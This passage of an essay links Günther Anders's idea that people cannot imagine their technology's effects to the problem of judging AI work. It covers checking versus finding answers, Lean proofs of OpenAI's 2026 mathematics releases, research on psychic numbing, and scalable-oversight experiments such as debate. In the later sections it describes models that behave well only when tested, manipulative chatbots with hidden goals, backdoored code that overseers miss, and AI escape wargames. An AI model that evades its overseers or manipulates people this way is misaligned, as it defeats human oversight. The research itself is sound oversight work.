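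In her essay for Political Theology Network, Schwarz also argues that the more closely people are integrated into a technological system, the less they know about its effects. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, she fears that a sense of responsibility wastes away if it isn't exercised. Together, these points suggest a vicious circle in which people who can't check a system defer to it, lose practice in asking what its work will do to others, and then see even less reason to check.

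Nobody appears to have measured this circle. Liang and colleagues provide evidence that poor foresight distorts ratings, which is one part of it, but the stakes in their study were purchases from an online shop. It is uncertain whether people who felt more would also check better. A link would not make the gaps one problem either, since almost any two human failings can make each other worse. For example, tiredness can make a nurse both careless and unkind, but a kind nurse may still misread a chart.

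## Whether work can be judged without being understood

If people can reliably judge work they don't understand, a good enough check would close the evaluation gap without improving anyone's imagination, and the evaluation gap and the Promethean gap would be separate problems. If sound judgement requires understanding, evaluators lack something much closer to what Anders thought people lacked. The answer depends on the work, and people have tried hardest to judge work without understanding it in mathematics.

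### Multiplying and factoring

It is often easier to check an answer than to find it. Take the primes 1,009 and 2,003. Anyone can multiply them with pencil and paper in a minute or two:

1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027

Suppose somebody has only the product and wants the two primes. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first 168 divisions fail, and the next one, by 1,009, succeeds. But anyone who receives the answer can check it with one multiplication.

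The difference grows very quickly as the primes get longer.

| Digits in each prime | Single-digit multiplications to check the answer | Primes to try, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,229 |
| 10 | 100 | about 455 million |
| 20 | 400 | about 2 billion billion |

Even clever methods of factoring large numbers are slow. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

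Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For the question "Does 2,021,027 have a factor between 2 and 1,100?", the certificate is the factor 1,009. Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer within such a time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

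A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". Someone can show that three colours are enough for a map, with no two neighbouring countries alike, by colouring it. Showing that three are *not* enough may take an enormous search, because nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such map. Evaluators of AI outputs often face the harder task. A thief can show that a payment system is unsafe by stealing one pound from it, but no demonstration that short could show that it is safe.

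### The dispute over open-ended work

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both helped to develop training on human feedback, think checking work is easier than producing it, even far outside formal problems. Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this holds for most research and development. Leike gave everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), such as that it is easier to see who won a game than to play it well, to compare phones than to build a better one, and to review a paper than to write it. This mattered to Leike because he wanted AI systems to do research on AI safety while people evaluated the results.

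John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that NP is a biased sample. It contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so we can't generalize from it to other problems. His counterexample is that anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for *every* program whether it will stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

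The counterexample is correct, but evaluators can get around it by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. This means rejecting some good programs, but it lets no bad ones through. It works only if the producer can supply such proofs, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a foreign policy.

Wentworth also used shopping as an example. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air in through cracks in the building. He thought this was a serious flaw that buyers and reviewers had overlooked, while Christiano thought the loss was smaller. Wentworth eventually ran an experiment with thermometers. Leike is surely right that comparing appliances is easier than building one, but Wentworth was worried about the qualities that buyers don't think to compare.

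In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei replaced the general claim with a list of conditions. The table applies them to a formal proof and a regional water supply plan.

| Wei's condition | Proof in a formal language | Thirty-year water plan |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good answer | Yes, once they agree on the statement | Only partly |
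| They can check an answer quickly | Usually | No, the results take decades |
| They can check many answers at once | Yes | No |
| The verdict closely tracks the real quality | Yes, as far as correctness goes | No, weather and politics also affect the result |
| They can rank answers by quality | No, a proof passes or fails | To some extent |

Wei noted that people can do some of the work of checking in advance, for example by writing an answer key before an exam. But he also noted that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. His "law" is that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, because developers can train a system against the check. If so, AI systems should improve fastest at tasks where people can most easily check their work. That is reassuring only if the skills don't carry over to tasks that are harder to check, and a system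 that learns to reason by proving theorems may also write more persuasive water plans.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers argued about checking without understanding long before AI systems wrote proofs. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. A computer carried out the second step, which was far too long for anyone to follow.

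The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a competent reader can check all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a kind of experiment. Tymoczko imagined Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that others begin to write "Simon says" in place of an argument. He thought relying on a computer was a similar appeal to authority, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

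Others replied that Tymoczko had overrated surveyability. The philosopher Paul Teller argued in 1980 that readers value it because it helps them check a proof, so a new way of checking doesn't change what "proof" means. In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also rest on experience, since anyone who accepts a long calculation is trusting whoever did it. Voevodsky's lemma supports them, since its flaw went unnoticed in several seminars for years. A machine may well be a better guide than a group of experts to whether a theorem is *true*.

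The replies do less to show that nothing is lost when nobody can see *why* the four-colour theorem is true. Gamburd points out that even in 1976 people understood the strategy, and that the machine did only the tedious part. Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full logical proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase, with those that humans have followed least at the top. He places the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 above the four-colour proof, because a machine also assembled the newer proof's strategy. He contrasts OpenAI's proof with the work of the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who used machine assistance on the same problem. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd expects the next step above OpenAI's proof to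 hold proofs so long and tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime.

### What Lean checks

The Navier–Stokes proof came with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A person or an AI system writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions that are also in that language.
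2. The author writes a proof, often with commands that tell Lean to fill in routine steps by itself.
3. Lean expands this into a complete proof, in which no step relies on the reader's good sense.
4. A small core program, the kernel, goes through the complete proof. It checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and that the whole proves the stated theorem.

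This arrangement greatly reduces what people have to trust. The author need not be careful or honest, because a bad proof will fail at the last step. A user must still check that the author has not left a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean allows in unfinished work, or added an axiom just to make the proof pass.

Training against a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof is much safer than training on human ratings, because the checker makes no mistakes that the training could exploit. But Gamburd observes that this training doesn't favour readable proofs over unreadable ones, because the reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof.

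People also have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean has a type for whole numbers from zero up, in which 3 − 5 equals 0. Somebody could use this type to prove that a shop's income minus its costs is never below zero, and Lean would accept the proof even though shops can lose money. Similarly, a theorem about all numbers that are both smaller than 3 and larger than 5 is true whatever it claims about them, because there are no such numbers.

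A one-line statement about an everyday subject is easy to inspect, but the statement of a modern theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. Verifying a proof therefore requires understanding the statement, but not the proof, which is usually much longer.

### Two proofs of the same theorem

A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot this true statement together with a false proof, which relied on the factorisation

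*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

The written proof is invalid because the two sides of its factorisation differ at *x* = 0, where the left is 1 and the right is −1. When asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Somebody who heard only that the proof had passed would think the written argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits how sharply a function can vary, assuming a bound on four additional derivatives of the input (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest results in the Lean code assume a bound on five, so they are weaker than the lemma, and they are proved differently. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both an estimate and the argument for it.

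None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but think the 166 pages need the same peer review as any other proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than telling whether a program will stop. Like Wentworth's counterexample, this argument concerns a method that would work in every case. A patient mathematician could still compare one page with the corresponding code.

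The mismatch hardly matters to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to those who want to know why, because the paper is written for them and the Lean code does not verify it.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had formal proofs for all ten results it published on 1 August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Its release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October was much larger and much less complete. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families, because a single finding may have several proofs or consequences.

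If each family has one main result, roughly 156 of those results (42%) come with a Lean proof and roughly 216 do not. The claims on famous problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times reported that the mathematical community had confirmed neither.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the next day. Infobae credits outside experts, while OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An internal audit would suggest that the company can catch some of its own errors, although in this case only after publication.

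For results without a Lean proof, readers depend on experts, who are scarce. OpenAI acknowledged this dependence in February, writing in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work is "hard to establish without expert review". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The overall figure of 42% therefore probably hides large differences between fields. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming.

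The manuscripts vary in quality, and opinions of them differ. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era.

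Sutherland, the MIT mathematician, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help people decide how far to trust the unchecked proofs. They deserve more trust if the model is right nine times in ten than if it is right one time in ten and OpenAI has picked out the best-looking attempts. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. All ten results in the August release had passed the checker, but experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

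On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is an algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain searches must take. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the review of the proof, including two who formulated the hypothesis in 1999, and that OpenAI published a Lean version at their request. If the proof holds, people will still have to work out how it affects the hundreds of papers that relied on the hypothesis. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet check or understand it.

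The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the October release called it the start of a process. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group said people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know. Lean can certify a proof in minutes or hours, but it doesn't reduce the time people need for this.

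### Work that no program can check

Most work has no formal statement. Suppose a water authority asks an AI system whether to build a reservoir or repair its pipes over the next thirty years. Its staff can check much of the answer without understanding all of it. They can redo the sums, look up the sources and ask a lawyer whether the plan is legal.

A water plan might assume, without saying so, that farms upstream will never need more water than they do today. Every figure in the plan could still be correct. A reviewer would notice the omission only if they understood water systems well enough to expect a paragraph on farms. Checking what a document contains is a poor way to find what it leaves out, and this is the best argument that judging open-ended work requires understanding it.

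A good track record can sometimes take the place of comprehension. If a system has completed *n* similar tasks without a failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

A run of 3,000 successes suggests a failure rate below one in a thousand. A weather service that issues one forecast a day could collect that many results in about eight years, and its users don't need to understand meteorology to benefit. A system that plans water supplies would need 3,000 successful plans to provide the same evidence, and each plan takes thirty years to judge. Inferring reliability from past successes also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it offers little protection against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

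The choice of a research direction is even harder to judge. A laboratory that picks one programme over another seldom learns what the other would have produced, so even a good result doesn't show that the laboratory chose well.

When people cannot check an answer, they may judge it by how it reads. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call this *epistemia*, the feeling of knowing something without having judged it. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a language model gives a single fluent answer, which the user can accept without comparing sources.

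Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that language models only continue patterns in text and that making them larger brings them no closer to the truth. Hundreds of new theorems are hard to reconcile with that view. The researchers do allow that outside mechanisms can tie a model's text to the facts, and a proof checker is one such mechanism. Their warning about readers doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

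### Approval and understanding

An evaluator who cannot check a result might ask for reasons instead. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that reasons can also mislead. He distinguishes using language to get somebody to do something, as in "Pass the salt", from using it to help somebody understand, as in explaining why a proof works. Both uses are legitimate, but reasons mislead when they look like an explanation and serve only to win approval.

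His example is a coding agent that has to reconcile two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. The report might be true, or it might be a phrase that heads off further questions, and the supervisor can't tell which from the report alone.

Lumbroso cites 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency.

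Much of what companies call human oversight requires a person only to approve or reject, which someone can do without understanding anything. Some coding agents, for instance, ask for permission to run commands whose effects the user can't realistically work out in time. Lumbroso objects to approving an action when nobody could recover the reasons for it. He doesn't object to quick approvals as such, since a one-word "yes" may follow careful thought.

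He proposes that agents record, for every important choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. The coding agent might write that it kept the newer version because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. An outsider can test this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the agent acts consistently with the record. An agent can still invent a reason, but it may fail the test. Comprehension audits, by contrast, test what the staff know.

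Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile application although he knew neither the programming language nor the platform. He tested whether the application did what he wanted and read the agents' reasons for their technical choices. He could verify the reasons that concerned the application's purpose, but he could only question the technical ones. He describes the episode as an illustration, not controlled evidence. An application could also do everything its owner asks and still leak its users' data, and the owner's tests would not reveal the leak unless he had thought to check for it.

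### Who has to picture the result

Verifying work without understanding it works best when someone can specify in advance everything that would make the work good, and a reliable check covers all of it. Pure mathematics comes closest to this. A theorem only has to be true, so an evaluator who understands its statement and trusts the checker doesn't need to imagine any further consequences.

People can sometimes judge work by observing its consequences instead of imagining them. A hospital can try an AI-written staff rota on one ward for a week and go back to the old one if it fails. This doesn't require much foresight, but it only works if any harm is small, reversible and quick to appear. Building a reservoir doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does launching a nuclear strike.

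Even with a perfect check, someone must decide what to check for. Suppose a region wants a program that stations its ambulances to minimize the average wait. Of every 100 calls, 95 come from the city and 5 from remote farms.

| Plan | Wait in the city | Wait on the farms | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 8.70 minutes |
| B | 8 minutes | 25 minutes | 8.85 minutes |

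A program that chooses plan A has done exactly what the region asked. Lean could certify this, so nobody needs to understand the code to know that the average wait is as short as it can be. But people on the farms will wait an hour for an ambulance, and someone has to think of them before writing the requirement.

Thinking of the farms takes foresight, which a good adviser or a simulation could provide. How much an hour's wait should count is a separate question, like how much the deaths in the heatwave plan should count, and checking the program more carefully would not answer it.

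## Whether either gap can be narrowed

If the two gaps are one problem, the same kind of remedy should narrow both. But Anders recommended exercises for the imagination and thought everyone needed them equally, while AI researchers recommend help from experts and machines, which makes sense only if some evaluators are better than others. Psychologists have tested ideas close to Anders's, and AI researchers have tested their own proposals.

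### Exercises for the imagination

Anders wrote "Commandments" largely as a list of thoughts to have on waking. The first is "Atom", because nobody should start the day under the illusion that the world is stable. He also asked readers to widen their sense of time until distant generations seemed like neighbours. He told them to "violently widen" their narrow capacity to imagine, and their even narrower capacity to feel, until they could take in what they were doing and accept or reject it.

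The method has some logic, because although nobody can feel a hundred thousand deaths, anyone can be alarmed at feeling nothing about them. Anders wanted readers to notice their limits, be terrified by them, and use that terror to overcome them. He also thought that only "daily repeated acts" could hold off the danger, so he didn't expect the effect of a single fright to last. But the essay doesn't explain how anyone would know that the exercise had worked.

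Anders made no exception for experts. He wrote that "we all, as human beings, are equally incompetent" when the end of the world is at stake, and that politicians and military men hold their positions through an accident of the division of labour. He called it folly to think them more competent than anyone else.

People know different amounts about the bomb, though they may all have the same right to object to it and, whatever their training, be about equally bad at imagining its victims. The scientists who in 1949 advised against building the hydrogen bomb used estimates that most citizens could not have made. This difference in knowledge matters little for the Promethean gap, because Anders thought people already had the knowledge and lacked the response. But it matters a great deal for the evaluation gap, because an evaluator who lacks knowledge can get help from someone who has it.

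### Two hundred thousand birds

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The authorities were likely to base part of their damages claim on contingent valuation, which surveys people on what they would pay for something without a market price. Exxon hired researchers to test such surveys. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people would pay more to prevent more harm. One of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had not influenced their choice of questions, though a finding that such surveys were unreliable would suit the company.

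Researchers asked separate groups of people in shopping malls what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The average offers, now famous in psychology, were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer in proportion to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $800 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $8,000 |

A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by 10%.

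The amounts people offered were unlikely to rise in strict proportion to the number of birds, since few households could afford to give $8,000. Critics pointed out that the questionnaires described the birds as a share of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so respondents may have thought all three losses were small. Each person also saw only one of the numbers, and people generally pay more attention to size when they can compare two options side by side.

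With those reservations, the offers suggest that people's reactions to harm have an upper limit. They don't support Anders's stronger claim that reactions break down as the harm grows, because people did not offer less money to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000.

### One child or millions

The psychologist Paul Slovic comes closer to the stronger claim in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007). He uses the term "psychic numbing", which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had applied to rescue workers at Hiroshima who shut off their feelings to keep working. Slovic argues that each additional death adds less to what people feel. They feel very strongly about saving one person, but hardly anybody feels the difference between saving 87 and saving 88. He also suggests that compassion may shrink as the number of victims rises, which is close to Anders's upper threshold.

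In an experiment published in 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes for refugee camps. People valued a programme that would save 4,500 lives more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the share of people saved. They clearly failed to value lives consistently, but the experiment doesn't show that people feel less when a disaster is larger.

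The best-known evidence for that is the *identifiable-victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants five dollars for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. The first group gave $2.83 on average and the second gave $1.17.

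Other participants first learned that people tend to give more to named victims. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. Learning about the bias removed most of the difference, but by making people less generous to Rokia. Anders also began by making people aware of their limits, but he hoped this would make them respond more strongly.

Later work casts doubt on the effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the comparison in a preregistered study of 1,004 people and found no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. Participants made hypothetical donations, so the replication was not exact. But a 2016 review of many studies by Lee and Feeley had also found an average correlation of only 0.05, which means that naming a victim explained about a quarter of one percent of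 the variation in people's responses.

People are often insensitive to numbers, but the evidence that their feelings collapse as the numbers grow is weak. These experiments also measured willingness to help, and someone who gives no more for a million strangers than for one child might still find it unbearable to kill the child or the strangers.

### Whether feeling can be trained

Some experiments have tried to enlarge compassion directly. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng et al., 2013), 41 adults trained for half an hour a day over two weeks. One group practised compassion towards different people, including strangers, and the other practised reinterpreting upsetting events to make them less upsetting. In a money game afterwards, the compassion group spent nearly twice as much as the other group to help a player who had been treated unfairly.

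That is a change in conduct, but the study was small and the participants had only one victim to think about. *The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed trials of such training and found that compassion increased only when the meditation teacher was also a co-author of the study or when the comparison group was on a waiting list. An enthusiastic teacher might account for much of the benefit.

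A test outside the laboratory came in September 2015, when newspapers printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Greece. Slovic and colleagues later found that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose about a hundredfold, then mostly faded within weeks. But the number of monthly donors rose about tenfold, and nearly all of them were still giving months later.

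The donors kept giving after the surge of attention faded because they had committed themselves in advance. This is probably the most useful result for Anders's programme, since it suggests that a short-lived feeling can have lasting effects. No experiment appears to have produced what he asked for, a lasting increase in feeling that keeps pace with the number of victims.

### A model between novices and experts

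Research on the evaluation gap starts from the difference in competence between a model and the people overseeing it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adapted *sandwiching*, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results at the end. These people are in roughly the position that everyone might be in with a more advanced system, except that experts can still check their answers.

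The experiment simplified this design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some came from school, university and professional exams. Others concerned short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Participants could question a chatbot in any way they liked.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
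| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals using the model closed more than half of the distance between unaided people and experts. They also did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply copying it. Some asked it about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between so that earlier mistakes could not carry over. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for the passage themselves.

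The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others because they outscored the model without help, at 84% and 89%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Even so, people with ordinary abilities and an unreliable assistant made much better judgements than they could have alone, and anyone could check the improvement against an answer key. Psychologists have not found this kind of improvement for grief.

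### From critique to debate

The participants in that experiment had to think of the right questions themselves. An AI critic can do some of this work by pointing out possible flaws in an output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics sometimes invented problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their outputs were also harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models grow.

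Debate adds a reply from the system that did the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a pull request too large for a person to read carefully:

1. One AI system writes the code.
2. A second system claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first system traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
4. The second system picks out one step, which calls a software library, and claims that the library doesn't do what the first system says.
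5. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version.
6. A person looks up the version and decides who is right.

The person never has to understand the pull request. If developers train both systems to win and one makes a false claim, its opponent should lead the judge to the false step. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, under ideal conditions, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems this way than alone.

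This can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose a proof has a billion steps and the critic can always tell which half contains an error. Halving the proof 30 times leaves a single step, because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. The judge checks only that step, whereas reading the whole proof would take about 300 years.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The critic may know that a proof is wrong without knowing where. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into many hard ones, so that neither side can find the error. An honest critic who must pick one of a hundred steps has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose on its own in an early experiment.

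Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this problem. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low.

Suppose that an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is false. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

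0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without saying which step is wrong. If a prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it has no good way to show which probability is wrong.

Some correct arguments fail too. If each step really had a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, but the prover would gain very little by challenging an estimate that was off by less than one percentage point. The method therefore needs *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For code, this could mean supplying many overlapping tests so that no single test has to be decisive. Without a stable argument, the judge will reject even correct work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake.

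The July 2026 version of their paper also corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected theorem still describes idealised debaters and a judge who answers the narrow questions correctly, so only experiments can show how well real judges do.

### Early results and growing differences in ability

The most encouraging early experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges may have benefited mainly from seeing the evidence.

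Another 2024 paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, also used tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judges, all of which were AI models. On these tasks, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the questions directly. Both papers used models that are now old, but the contrast between their results suggested that debate was better at supplying missing facts than at improving judgement.

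Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. For two players with ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. But general ability may not carry over fully to a particular oversight task, and the researchers measured how far it did in four games between AI models.

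They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so five links that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. These are their estimates for an overall difference of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
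| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from an imaginary company | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger. Debate did best because greater capability made judges better at judging but barely helped debaters mislead them. This is encouraging, but debate still failed about half the time, which is far from a safety guarantee. The overseers were also all AI models, and on one of the four sets of debate questions, greater capability did little to improve either judges or debaters.

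### People and machines as judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments with human judges. The five experiments involved 507 people and covered unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants judged a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend an assigned answer, which might be false.

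| What people used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant but modest in practical terms. There were only two possible answers, so if the debate had merely confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the gain. The people with a single adviser began at 51.3%, so they could not have gained in this way. Combining votes did better, and discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

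AI judges that had not been instructed to hold a false belief often started at around 85% accuracy or higher, so they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

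Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such uneven results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model produced and criticised answers, and a weaker one judged them. Debate helped three pairs, in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic.

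Where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. When wrong answers are common, this is the most damaging error. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and it takes fewer resources than a debate.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of help for people whom an AI system was trying to manipulate. 120 people discussed decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. For half of them, a weaker model read the conversation and sent private warnings. Manipulation succeeded 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. But the warnings also made people suspicious of honest advice, so honest chatbots succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often. In one case, the weaker model flagged an ordinary recommendation to seek the best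 expected return as possible manipulation.

### Training with a critic

These experiments tested finished models. But the evaluation gap can widen during training, as a model learns whatever its evaluator mistakenly rewards, so a remedy has to work then too.

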